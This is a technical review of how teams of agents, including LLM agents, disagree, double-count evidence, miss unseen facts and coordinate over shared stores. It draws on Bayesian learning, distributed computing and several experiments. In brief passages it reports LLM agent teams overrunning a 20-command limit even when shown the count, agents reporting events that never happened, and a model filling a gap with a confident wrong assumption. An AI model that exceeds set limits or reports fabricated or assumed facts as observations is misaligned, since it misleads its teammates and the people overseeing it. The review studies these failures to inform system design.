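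*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that a tiny doubt about a source can leave a large disagreement in the long run. In its two-state example, two people see the same endless series of signals. Each is almost sure that the signals are right at a rate very close to some figure, but allows a small chance that they carry no information. Suppose Ada's figure is 80% and Ben's is 82%, with margins too narrow to overlap, and their priors for state A are 1/3 and 2/3. If the signal for A turns up 80% of the time, Ada becomes nearly certain of A, but Ben, who expected 82%, concludes that the signals are uninformative and stays at 2/3. If it turns up 82% of the time, Ben becomes nearly certain and Ada stays at 1/3. Both keep their priors if the frequency is one that neither expected. Their beliefs therefore end up at least about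 1/3 apart, and each expects in advance to learn the truth while the other fails to.

Acemoglu and colleagues use an example to defend the general idea of ignoring a signal because it is too frequent, though doing so when it is only slightly too frequent may seem odd. Nuclear residue at three sites in a country is strong evidence of a secret weapons programme. But if inspectors find residue in every building they test, a faulty instrument becomes the more likely explanation.

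The general theorem is that for every standard model of learning from a known source, some vanishingly small doubt, though not necessarily every such doubt, produces lasting disagreement. In one standard family of cases, agreement breaks down if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but survives if it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that beliefs can stay close for a long time before they diverge. An agent that works on a task for a few hours will not see an endless series of signals, so the scanner example is the more practical warning.

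Mailath and Samuelson studied agents whose models include different variables. For example, one analyst might forecast a share price from a firm's debts and cash reserves, while another uses recent price trends. Each agent ignores the variables outside its model but otherwise reasons perfectly, and it knows the true probability of the event being forecast for every combination of the variables it does consider. The agents then announce and revise their beliefs in rounds, as in the work of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis. They may still disagree at the end, but one cannot be certain the event will occur while another is certain it won't.

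Even when two agents agree, both can be badly wrong. In one of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, two variables each equal 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. Agent 1 considers and observes only the first variable, and agent 2 only the second.

| First variable | Second variable | Agent 1's belief | Agent 2's belief | Correct belief given both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 9/16 | 7/8 |
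| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 9/16 | 9/16 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 9/16 | 1/2 | 7/8 |

When the variables are 0 and 1, both agents believe 1/2, and the correct belief is 1/8. In every row, the correct belief lies outside the range of the two agents' beliefs, so no average of them could equal it. Mailath and Samuelson prove that this must happen in some states if the agents' models do not overlap and the event depends on variables from every model. It happens because all the variables together determine whether the event occurs, but no agent considers enough of them to be certain in every state.

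Giving one agent more information can even make another agent's beliefs worse. In another of their examples, an agent's model contains three variables, but the agent observes only the first and has to infer the second from another agent's announced belief. It gets the event's probability exactly right in four of the eight possible states. If the other agent also observes the third variable, its announcement no longer reveals the second, and the first agent does not get the probability exactly right in any state.

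Mailath and Samuelson also find that agents who talk will end up with similar beliefs, even if the evidence is widely scattered, when their predictions are closely correlated or their models have a large enough part in common. The agents need to interpret whatever evidence they see in similar ways. As a real example of people who didn't, Mailath and Samuelson cite a study of 75 professional forecasters of US inflation between 2007 and 2014, who seemed to revise their forecasts sensibly but kept to different models and went on disagreeing.

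### Evidence counted twice

Suppose two agents estimate the number of units on a pallet. Their errors are independent, and each has a variance of 4, or a typical error of 2 units. The standard way to combine independent estimates is to add their precisions (1 divided by the variance). Here 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the combined estimate has a variance of 2.

Both agents hold the combined estimate. If they exchange estimates again and each treats the other's as new, independent evidence, they add the inverse variances, 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and get a variance of 1. But they have only averaged a number with itself, so the true variance is still 2. After five such exchanges, they would calculate a variance of about 0.06, which implies a typical error of about 0.25 units, while the actual typical error would still be about 1.4 units.

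This false confidence makes an agent give new evidence too little weight. Suppose the combined estimate is 10 units, and a new count with a variance of 1 gives 7. An agent with the correct variance of 2 gives the new count two-thirds of the weight and moves to 8. An agent that has been through the five exchanges gives it 1/17 of the weight and moves only to 9.8. The two agents started with the same estimate and saw the same new count, but their estimates now differ by almost 2 units.

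Engineers who combine data from networks of sensors have a remedy for this, called covariance intersection. It is a rule for combining estimates when nobody knows how much evidence they have in common. Instead of adding the two precisions in full, it takes a weighted average of them:

1/v = w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two original estimates, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, v is the variance of the combined estimate, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The combined estimate is v(wx₁/v₁ + (1 − w)x₂/v₂). If v₁ and v₂ are both 2, v is also 2 for any w, however often the agents repeat the exchange. As long as v₁ and v₂ do not understate the errors in the original estimates, v never understates the error in the combined estimate, whatever evidence the original estimates share.

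The rule is safe, but it discards information when the estimates are independent. For the two original estimates of variance 4, it gives a combined variance of 4, although the correct value is 2. For a single quantity, it can do no better than keep the more precise of the two estimates. It is more useful for several quantities, when covariance matrices replace the variances. Suppose one agent knows a cart's position along an aisle with a variance of 1 and across it with a variance of 9, while another agent has the two variances reversed. With w = 1/2, the precision in each direction is (1 + 1/9)/2 = 5/9, so the combined variance is 1.8 in both directions.

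If the agents know where their estimates came from, they don't need such a cautious rule. The LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* includes an example. A coin is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, and someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, but neither knows whether the other saw the same one. Both see heads, so each gives a 90% probability that the coin favours heads. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is still 90%. If they saw different flips, it is about 99%. Since they don't know, their best answer is about 94%. If they had recorded which flip each of them saw, they would know which of the first two answers was right.

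Language model agents can make this mistake when they exchange ordinary text. If three agents report that 10 units are free, a fourth may count these as three separate confirmations, even though all three agents read the same stock record and their reports add no further evidence about what is on the shelf.

### Facts that no agent has seen

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, starts from cases where no agent's context contains the information needed to choose the right action. Let x be a possible state of the world, Ω(x) what the agent observes in that state, and C(x) the set of actions valid in that state. The observation-aliasing theorem is that a policy that always chooses a valid action exists if and only if, for every observation, all the states that could have produced it share at least one valid action.

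For the proof, take any observation. The agent does the same thing in every world that produces it, so if its action is always valid, that action must be valid in all of those worlds. Conversely, if each observation has an action that is valid in every world that produces it, a policy that chooses those actions always acts validly.

Suppose a stock record shows 10 units and the shelf holds either 10 or 6. A cautious agent can safely promise 6, because the shelf holds at least that many in either case, but it cannot safely promise 7. If the agent has to state exactly how many units are on the shelf, no answer is correct in both cases, so reasoning alone cannot guarantee the right one.

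As a corollary, Heng shows that agents talking only to each other learn nothing that their combined observations did not already contain. An agent's first-round message depends only on what it has observed, and its later messages depend only on that and on earlier messages. By induction, the whole conversation depends only on the team's combined observations. If two worlds look the same to the team as a whole, the agents will have the same conversation and take the same action in both. Talk still helps when one agent has seen something that another has not, as with the first sales agent's promise.

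Random guessing helps only to a limited extent. Suppose k worlds look alike to the agent and no two of them share a valid action. The agent's probabilities of acting validly in each world then sum to at most 1, so in at least one world it succeeds with probability at most 1/k. The agent can do better if the sets of valid actions overlap. For example, if the valid actions in three worlds are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, choosing a, b or c with equal probability succeeds with probability 2/3 in every world.

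These results follow almost directly from the definitions, and Heng credits the underlying idea to older work on reinforcement learning and distributed computing. The results are mainly useful for diagnosis. When a team of agents fails, an engineer can check whether any agent had seen the deciding fact before paying for a stronger model or another round of review.

Heng also tested the prediction on a language model, gpt-6-sol, with 40 pairs of tasks. Each task was a log of 60 events in which three teams committed, reverted or reapplied changes to a shared parameter, and the model had to name the current version. Heng removed the last event from one task in each pair, which left three possible answers, so guessing would get about 13 of 40 right. With the event visible, the model solved all 40 tasks under every condition. With it hidden, the results were as follows:

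| Condition | Correct with the event hidden |
|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 12, 17 or 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 13 of 39 |
| A query tool that cannot reveal the event | 13 of 40 |
| A query tool that can read any event | 40 of 40 |
| One added sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 |

None of the scores between 12 and 17 is significantly better than chance. Heng built the hidden tasks so that the prompt was identical for all three answers. The theorem therefore already implied that extra reasoning could not help, and the experiment does not measure how often real tasks are like this. It does show that the missing event caused the failures, since the same model got everything right once it had the event.

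The models failed in different ways. The stated confidence of gpt-6-sol fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, so its confidence partly reflected that it was guessing. In a companion study with 80 new tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 named the version that had been current before the hidden event in 76 of them, as if that event had changed nothing, and this was always wrong. An agent that fills a gap with an assumption is more dangerous to other agents than one that reports its doubt, because they may mistake the assumption for an observation.

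### Pieces that do not fit together

Agents can also have all the relevant information between them and still hold beliefs that, taken together, describe no possible world. In the simplest case, three agents are each in charge of one yes-or-no value, labeled A, B and C. One check requires A and B to be equal, another requires B and C to be equal, and a third requires A and C to differ. Any two of these checks can pass together, but not all three.

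Heng's numerical example is a beam 1 metre long. A design agent converts its length to 1,000 millimetres. A fabrication agent converts that to inches, but divides by 25 instead of 25.4 and gets 40 inches instead of 39.37. A cost agent correctly converts 40 inches back to metres and gets 1.016 metres. Each conversion looks plausible by itself, and the error shows only when someone compares the final length with the original.

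According to a theorem that Heng adapts from earlier work, a network of reversible translations is consistent exactly when translating a value around any loop returns the original value. Checking this takes little work. An engineer picks enough links to connect all the agents without forming a loop, carries one value along them, and tests each remaining link. For the three beam agents, this takes one test. If the links form no loops, as in a chain of agents or a hub with spokes, checking between neighbours is enough.

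To find out how often such loops fail in practice, Heng examined public results from a yearly contest in which programs link equivalent terms across seven ontologies (formal vocabularies) about academic conferences. Heng looked for chains of links that made two distinct terms in one ontology equivalent, even though the links between each pair of ontologies seemed fine. Such chains appeared in 23 of the 45 complete networks from 2018 to 2024. In 2025, five of seven programs produced them. A typical chain merged "author" with "author of paper".

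A chain like this is a warning sign, but it does not prove that any particular link is wrong. In 2025, 41.7% of links on these chains were missing from the expert-made reference matching, compared with 27.0% of other links. The reference is incomplete, so a missing link may still be correct. These results come from matching programs, not from teams of language model agents.

Heng's experiment on merges did use a language model and comes close to a direct comparison of shared and separate views. Heng took 40 matching tasks with a hidden conflict of this kind. When one agent saw all the candidate links at once, it left no conflict in any task. When a separate agent handled each pair of ontologies and Heng merged the results, hidden conflicts remained in 9 of the 40. Checking each pair found none of these conflicts, while checking the whole network found all nine. Repairing them removed 47 links,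 although one well-chosen removal per conflict would have been enough. After the repair, the merged results' F1 score against the reference (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell slightly, from 0.796 to 0.774. The agent with the full view scored 0.803.

All 40 tasks contained a conflict from the start, so the figure of 9 in 40 does not estimate how often ordinary merges fail. The tasks were also small enough for one agent to see everything.

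### What a shared model removes and what it leaves

A shared model deals best with differences in evidence, provided that agents store the evidence itself. If the delivery note and the invoice are both in the store, any agent can compare them. But if agents store only conclusions, such as "probably matches", they are in the same position as Alice and Bob with their dice. Even with a shared model, agents can act on old copies, and someone has to decide what to share.

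A shared world model does less to resolve differences in interpretation. If agents A and B read the same log of three scanner reports, they still end with beliefs of 0.985 and 0.23. For them to agree, the shared model would also have to record how reliable the scanner is. The design by Mantsivoda and Gavrilina could hold this in its upper layer, which stores probabilities learned from past records. If that layer gives the scanner's accuracy as 80% and both agents use the figure, both arrive at 0.985. But if the scanner is right only 40% of the time, both are wrong, and they no longer have the disagreement that might have led someone to check the scanner. Agents built on different language models may also interpret the same entry differently.

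A store can prevent double counting if it records which readings each estimate is based on. An agent can then see that two estimates share a reading and count it once. Without such records, a store may make the problem worse. Suppose an agent reads "10 units free", reasons about it and writes "stock confirmed at 10". The store now has two entries based on the same evidence, and the next reader may treat them as independent.

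According to Heng's corollary, sharing cannot supply a fact that no agent has observed. Even a fact that every agent can see may not be enough. In Heng's experiments with a shared budget, teams overspent even though they could see the current total.

A shared model removes contradictory loops because each agent translates only to and from a central store. If the store holds the beam's length in millimetres, the fabrication agent can still convert it wrongly. It reads 1,000 millimetres, divides by 25 and cuts a beam of 40 inches, which is 1.016 metres. When it reports the finished length, it multiplies 40 by 25 and writes 1,000 millimetres back to the store. If the three agents had kept separate figures, the cost agent's would have exposed the mistake. In the shared model every entry agrees, so the 16-millimetre error goes unnoticed until someone measures the beam.

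## Theory: what agreement costs and what it can lose

A shared model can remove disagreements between agents and make it much easier to plan what a team should do. Computer scientists have worked out how much easier. But to agree, agents have to wait for one another, and someone has to choose what to share. Any errors in the shared model also spread to the whole team.

### Planning for agents that see different things

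The standard model of a cooperating team with separate observations is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) defines it for two agents as the tuple M = ⟨S, A₁, A₂, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world |
| A₁, A₂ | The actions open to each agent |
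| P(s′ given s, a₁, a₂) | The probability of each next state, which depends on both actions |
| R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) | One reward for the whole team |
| Ω₁, Ω₂ | The observations each agent can receive |
| O(o₁, o₂ given s, a₁, a₂, s′) | The probability of each pair of observations |
| T | The number of steps |

In their main example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Each knows only its own coordinates, and sometimes a robot tries to move but stays in place. A local policy tells one robot what to do after any sequence of its own observations, and a joint policy is a set of local policies, one per robot. A planner can work out both policies together beforehand, but each robot must then follow its own without seeing what the other sees.

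Finding the best joint policy is computationally hard. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) examines the problem of deciding whether any joint policy earns an expected reward of at least K within T steps, where T is smaller than the number of states. With two or more agents, this problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time. With a single agent, the problem is only PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and exact algorithms take exponential time.

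In their proof, the difficulty comes from each agent seeing only its own part of the problem. Suppose a floor has 1,024 by 1,024 squares, with rules about which types of tile may lie next to each other. The environment picks two squares at random and shows each agent one of them. Each agent names a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, or if both agents got the same square and named different tiles. Picking the squares takes only 40 steps, but a team that never loses a point must have a valid tiling of more than a million squares built into its policies. An agent that saw both squares would not need that tiling, because it could choose two tiles that fit together.

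Messages can remove this difficulty if they are free and complete. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) classified planning problems by what the agents observe and what their messages cost.

| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages that may have a cost | Free and complete messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
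| Their observations together determine the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together still leave the state uncertain | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. Planning is easier when messages carry no penalty. Each agent can then report everything it sees without hurting the team, because its teammates can ignore what they do not need, and the team faces the same problem as a single planner with all the observations. The table compares how hard planning is, not how well the resulting plans perform. Blind agents are easier to plan for than agents with partial views, but they would usually get less reward.

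Goldman and Zilberstein proved that when messages carry a penalty, allowing agents to send them does not make any of the classes of problem they studied easier in the worst case. They also proved that if the agents' combined observations determine the state and every message carries the same penalty, no language is better than exchanging raw observations. If longer messages carry a larger penalty, a robot may do better to send just one coordinate, or its distance from a known landmark.

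A convention can sometimes replace a shared state. If there is only one possible meeting place and neither robot's movements affect the other's, each robot can plan its own route there, and the problem becomes P-complete.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür cite the gap between NEXP and PSPACE as a reason dialogue should help household robots. The theorems justify only a weaker expectation for LLM agents, because they concern optimal plans in the worst case, computed from known probabilities. A language model choosing its next step from a prompt does not compute such a plan, and its messages are not free because they use up context.

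### What each agent thinks the other believes

Agents with separate observations often have to reason about each other's beliefs. In *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs*, Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling illustrate this with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other gold. One agent, the listener, hears roars that are a noisy sign of where the tiger is. Only the other agent, the opener, can open doors, and it cannot hear the roars. The listener signals "left" or "right" once it is more than 80% sure where the tiger is. When the opener opens a door, the world resets and the tiger is placed at random again.

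To interpret a signal, the opener has to know what the listener must have believed to send it. The listener never observes the doors opening. Opening a door resets the problem and makes the roars heard earlier useless, so the listener has to work out when its signal would have convinced the opener to open one.

Zettlemoyer and colleagues define these nested beliefs level by level. An agent's level-0 belief is a probability distribution over states of the world, given its own history. Its level-1 belief is a joint distribution over states and the other agents' level-0 beliefs, and its level-n belief covers states and the others' beliefs at level n − 1. To compute these beliefs, an agent has to consider the histories the others might have had. With two possible observations per step, there are more than a million possible histories after 20 steps. The paper's algorithm discards histories that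 make no difference, which keeps the computation small in several test problems, but the computation still grows exponentially in the worst case.

A common log of roars, signals and opened doors would make most of this unnecessary, because the opener could read the roars and the listener could read that a door had opened. More generally, Halpern and Moses (1990) state in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that if processors' knowledge is based on the contents of a common memory, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge among them all.

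LLM agents do not quite meet this condition, because they work from copies they read at different times. But a sales agent that can call a checked "reserve" method does not have to guess what the other agents know or plan.

### Agreement over an unreliable channel

Agents that communicate only by message may never reach common knowledge. Halpern and Moses explain why with an older puzzle about two generals on opposite hills. The generals will win only if they attack together, and neither will attack unless he is certain the other will too. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

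General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so A will not attack yet. B realizes this and sends an acknowledgement, but B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge it in turn, and so on. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows".

No number of messages is enough. Suppose a protocol worked with k + 1 delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the generals always attack together, the receiver must attack even if it is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and k messages are enough. Repeating the argument reduces the number to zero, but with no messages B would never have heard of the plan. Halpern and Moses prove that when communication is not guaranteed, the only facts that can become common knowledge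 are those that would have become so without any messages.

Uncertain timing can prevent common knowledge even when delivery is reliable. Suppose each message arrives either at once or after a delay of ε. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another ε, so the agents never reach common knowledge, even if ε is a nanosecond. They can reach it if they share a clock and the message states when A sent it, because ε after that time both know that it has arrived.

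These results rule out certainty, but few practical tasks need it. If each messenger gets through with an independent probability of 90%, A can send three and attack regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. The chance that A attacks alone is then 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. More generally, *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) suggests either requiring a weaker form of coordination or describing time coarsely enough that nearly simultaneous events count as simultaneous.

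A shared store avoids most of the problem because agents do not have to act at the same moment, but they still depend on messages to and from the store. Suppose the first sales agent reserves 7 units and the reply gets lost. The agent cannot tell whether the reservation exists, so it tries again. Only 3 units are free now, so the method rejects the call. The agent then tells its customer that the goods are gone, even though they are reserved for that customer. Engineers usually prevent this by giving each request a unique number, so that the store can recognize a repeat and resend the original answer.

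### What happens when a link fails

Companies often keep copies of a record in several places, so that agents can work quickly and carry on if one machine breaks. The CAP theorem limits what such copies can do. The letters stand for consistency, availability and partition tolerance, where a partition is a failure that cuts off some machines from others. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it for asynchronous networks, which have no common clock and no limit on message delay. In such a network, if messages can be lost, no system can implement a readable and writable object that always has both of these properties:

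- Consistency: the object is linearizable, meaning that every operation appears to take effect at one instant between its request and its response. A read that starts after a write has finished therefore never returns the older value.
- Availability: every request that reaches a working machine gets a response.

To see why, suppose the Leeds and Lyon offices each hold a copy of the stock record showing 10 free units, and the link between them fails. An agent in Leeds reserves 7. An agent in Lyon then asks how many are free. The Lyon system can either return 10, which is out of date, or wait for an update from Leeds that may never arrive.

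The company has to choose in advance. It can let Lyon keep selling and risk promising 14 units, or it can make Lyon's customers wait until the link works again. If it keeps only one copy, in Leeds, it has chosen to make them wait, because agents in Lyon can't read that copy while the link is down.

*Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) points out that nobody can choose whether the network fails, which makes the common summary of the theorem, "pick two of three", misleading. It also derives a numerical relationship between inconsistency, unavailability and network latency, so a slow link forces a milder version of the choice between consistency and availability. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) finds that people use the theorem's terms ambiguously and recommends asking how much each operation slows down when the network does.

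An agent's context resembles a copy that can always be read, however out of date it is. The theorem does not formally cover this case, but the designer faces a similar trade-off between waiting for a new reading and acting on an old one.

### Which updates need no coordination

Some records can stay available during a failure and still agree afterwards. In 2011, Shapiro, Preguiça, Baquero and Zawirski described a family of these called conflict-free replicated data types. Each copy accepts updates on its own, and a merge rule combines the copies later. The result must not depend on the order in which the copies merge, how they are grouped, or how often the same merge is repeated.

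A list of observations that only grows has such a rule, since merging two lists means taking every entry in either. A count of deliveries also works if each office keeps a separate subtotal. If Leeds has recorded 4 and Lyon 3, each copy has both subtotals and a total of 7 after a merge. Merging again changes nothing, because the copies keep the larger figure for each office instead of adding the figures. This also keeps agents from counting one piece of evidence twice.

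The CALM theorem (consistency as logical monotonicity) describes more generally what agents can compute without coordination. Hellerstein conjectured it in 2010, and Ameloot, Neven and Van den Bussche later proved a formal version. A distributed program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, which means that new information never makes it withdraw an earlier conclusion. For example, "Has anyone reported damage to this pallet?" is monotonic because a yes stays a yes, whereas "Are 7 units free?" is not, because news of another reservation can turn a yes into a no.

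Preventing overselling therefore requires coordination. Leeds and Lyon could record sales in a mergeable counter, but after the link recovered both copies would show 10 − 7 − 7 = −4, a figure that should never have occurred. If nobody cancels reservations, "we have promised more than 10" is a monotonic conclusion, so agents can detect overselling without coordination even though they cannot prevent it that way.

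Heng proves that, for the same reason, separate checks by each agent cannot protect any shared budget. Either a single ledger must check the total before each purchase takes effect, or the designers must divide the budget into quotas. With quotas of 7 units for Leeds and 3 for Lyon, both offices can sell safely while the link is down. Quotas are less flexible, however, since Lyon has to refuse an order for 7 units even if Leeds sells nothing.

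Heng tested both remedies with teams of LLM agents on a task with a limit of 20 commands per team, using only five trials per condition. Without intervention, teams used 57 to 72 commands. Showing them the current count lowered the median from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. No team exceeded it when the harness blocked the 21st command, or when one agent had a quota of 14 and another had 6.

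### Sharing part of the state

Agents can share some of their information and keep the rest private. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2013) formalizes this case. At each step, all agents have common information Cₜ, and each agent i also has private information Lₜⁱ. The method introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only Cₜ and gives each agent a prescription γₜⁱ, a rule that assigns an action to every possible value of the agent's private information. The agent then applies this rule to its actual private information and takes the action aₜⁱ = γₜⁱ(Lₜⁱ).

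The coordinator doesn't have to be built, because every agent has Cₜ and can do the same calculation to get the same prescriptions. The team's problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process for one decision maker, whose belief, given Cₜ, covers the state of the world and every agent's private information. This shared belief also replaces the endless chain of nested beliefs, because all agents compute it from the same common information.

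Suppose the shared record shows 10 free units. Each sales agent privately learns whether its customer wants 3 units or 7, with equal probability, and must promise the whole order or decline it. If both agents accept only orders for 3, they sell 3 units on average. Among rules that never oversell, the best is for one agent to accept any order and the other to accept only orders for 3, which raises the average to 6.5. If the agents told each other the order sizes first, they could sell 8.25 on average. Exchanging the sizes is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than the extra 1.75 units are worth.

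Hard problems remain hard after the reformulation. With 2 actions and 20 possible pieces of private information, an agent has 2²⁰ prescriptions, and two agents have about a trillion pairs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that no polynomial-time method can turn these team problems into single-agent problems of polynomial size unless complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are the same. The approach is most practical when agents keep little private information, for example because they regularly write what they learn to the common store.

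### Choosing what to share

The designer also has to decide which data fields each agent should see. Heng calls an agent's context sufficient if situations that allow different actions always look different in it. The designer wants as few fields as possible, but Heng proves that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This is the set cover problem, because each field distinguishes some pairs of situations and the designer needs the fewest fields that together distinguish every pair with different valid actions.

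It is much easier to find a sufficient set that may not be the smallest. Heng uses a loop that starts with no fields and looks for two situations that have the same values in the current fields but allow different actions. For a sales agent, these might be a record with 10 units free and one with 3, since only the first allows a promise of 7. The loop adds the lowest-cost field that distinguishes them, here the number of free units, and searches again. When it finds no more such pairs, it removes any unnecessary fields.

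Heng tested this on 200 simulated purchasing projects with about 12 possible fields each. The rules changed two or three times per project, for example to require special approval for hazardous goods. Each field had a size from 1 to 4, which approximated the space it takes up in a context.

| Fields shown | Cost, as a share of all fields | Invalid purchases accepted | Valid purchases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
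| All fields | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| The original fields, with the original rules | 19.5% | 3,961 | 0 |
| The original fields, with updated rules | 19.5% | 0 | 2,618 |
| Fields the loop chose, rechecked at each rule change | 28.0% | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest sufficient fields | 25.5% | 0 | 0 |

The loop came close to the minimum cost, but the choice of fields needed updating as the rules changed. In 50 projects, a final rule introduced a purchasing freeze that no field recorded, and the loop correctly reported that it could not find a sufficient set of fields.

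The loop's zeros were guaranteed because a program could check every situation in these small simulated worlds, which involved no language model. A real company would first have to list the situations that might arise, and the loop cannot detect a distinction missing from that list. The 28% figure shows that sharing everything can be wasteful, but it does not predict the saving for LLM agents.

### Losing independent errors

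Agents that disagree can correct one another. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. With 11 such judges, the figure is about 92%. If all three judges copy their answer from one model that is also right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If they all copy the model on half the questions and judge independently on the rest, the majority is right 74.2% of the time. Voting helps only if the judges are better than chance. If three independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

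Copying also makes agreement less informative. When three independent judges with 70% accuracy all give the same answer, that answer is right about 93% of the time. If all three instead copy one model with 70% accuracy, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time.

This is an argument against sharing conclusions too early, not against sharing evidence. Suppose each of three judges has an independent clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. If they put their clues in a common store, any judge can follow the majority and be right 78.4% of the time. Accuracy falls if one judge records a verdict and the others adopt it without using their own clues. Giving agents separate contexts does not guarantee independence, because agents built on the same language model may make the same mistakes.

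Sharing evidence can still do harm when agents' beliefs determine what evidence they collect next. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) models scientists who repeatedly use whichever of two methods they think is better, and who see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone sees all the results, a few unlucky ones can persuade the whole group to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In less connected groups, some scientists keep testing the better method for longer. These groups found it more often but took longer to agree.

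Pooling early results can make it more likely that every agent abandons the better option. Suppose three agents each try one delivery from a new supplier that is on time 60% of the time. They start with no view about its reliability and will return to their old supplier, which they know is on time 50% of the time, if the new one seems worse. If they pool their results, all three give up when at most one delivery is on time, which happens 35.2% of the time. If each agent sees only its own result, all three give up only when all three deliveries are late, which happens 6.4% of the time. Any agent that continues can later tell the others what it has found.

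Zollman's historical example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no such bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea until Marshall and Warren revived it in the 1980s. Zollman argues that diversity should last long enough to produce good evidence and then end. In the model, strong initial opinions also preserve diversity, but scientists with both strong opinions and few connections may never settle on the better method.

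Later work narrowed the claim. In 2017, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran models of this kind with other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that fewer connections helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data per round and two methods of nearly equal quality. In easier cases, well-connected groups were about as accurate as sparsely connected ones and learned faster. Frey and Šešelja found that the effect of connections also depended heavily on the model's assumptions about how scientists interact and choose theories.

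The argument therefore gives little reason to hide stock levels or reservations from agents, since reading them does not affect what evidence they collect. It applies more to learned regularities like those Mantsivoda and Gavrilina would store in their model's upper layer. If that layer rates a supplier as unreliable after a few late deliveries, every agent may stop ordering from it, and the rating will never improve. The designers could keep the shared rating and still send the supplier an occasional small order.

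## Experiments with agents that hold private views and talk

In theory, agents with separate views can plan as well as one agent that sees everything, provided they can report all their observations without penalty. Language model agents can easily send messages, but in experiments they often leave out facts their teammates need and sometimes report things that never happened. Both faults also matter for a shared world model, because it contains only what somebody enters.

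### Two household robots with private maps

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür studied two household robots that start in different rooms of a simulated house and cannot read each other's world graphs. One has four legs and the other is a humanoid. Only the humanoid can clean, fill or switch on objects. A typical task is to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. The simulator carries out every movement perfectly, so failures come from planning and coordination.

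There were three main conditions. In the first, the robots could not send messages. In the second, a robot that sent a message could not act on that turn. In the third, each decision could include both a message and an action.

To measure how well the robots' pictures of the house matched, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür listed the entities (rooms, furniture and objects) that each robot had seen, V₁ and V₂. They also compiled larger belief sets, B₁ and B₂, by adding whatever the other robot had mentioned. From these they computed three figures:

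- Observation convergence is the number of entities both robots have seen, divided by the number that at least one has seen: |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|.
- Belief convergence is the same ratio for the belief sets: |B₁ ∩ B₂| / |B₁ ∪ B₂|.
- The alignment gap is belief convergence minus observation convergence. It is positive if messages brought the two belief sets closer together.

Suppose the first robot has seen a table, a lamp and an apple, and the second has seen the table, the lamp and a kettle. They have two of the four entities in common, so observation convergence is 0.5. The effect of a message from the first robot depends on what the message mentions.

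| First robot mentions | Second robot's belief set | Belief convergence | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Table, lamp, kettle | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0 |
| The apple | Table, lamp, kettle, apple | 3/4 = 0.75 | +0.25 |
| A backpack that neither has seen | Table, lamp, kettle, backpack | 2/5 = 0.4 | −0.1 |

In the main comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlled both robots. The conflict rate is the share of joint decisions in which both robots chose the same action on the same target.

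| | Silent | Costed messages | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully completed | 0.706 | 0.529 | 0.412 |
| Conflict rate | 0.941 | 0.015 | 0.224 |
| Messages per task | 0 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| Observation convergence | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Belief convergence | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
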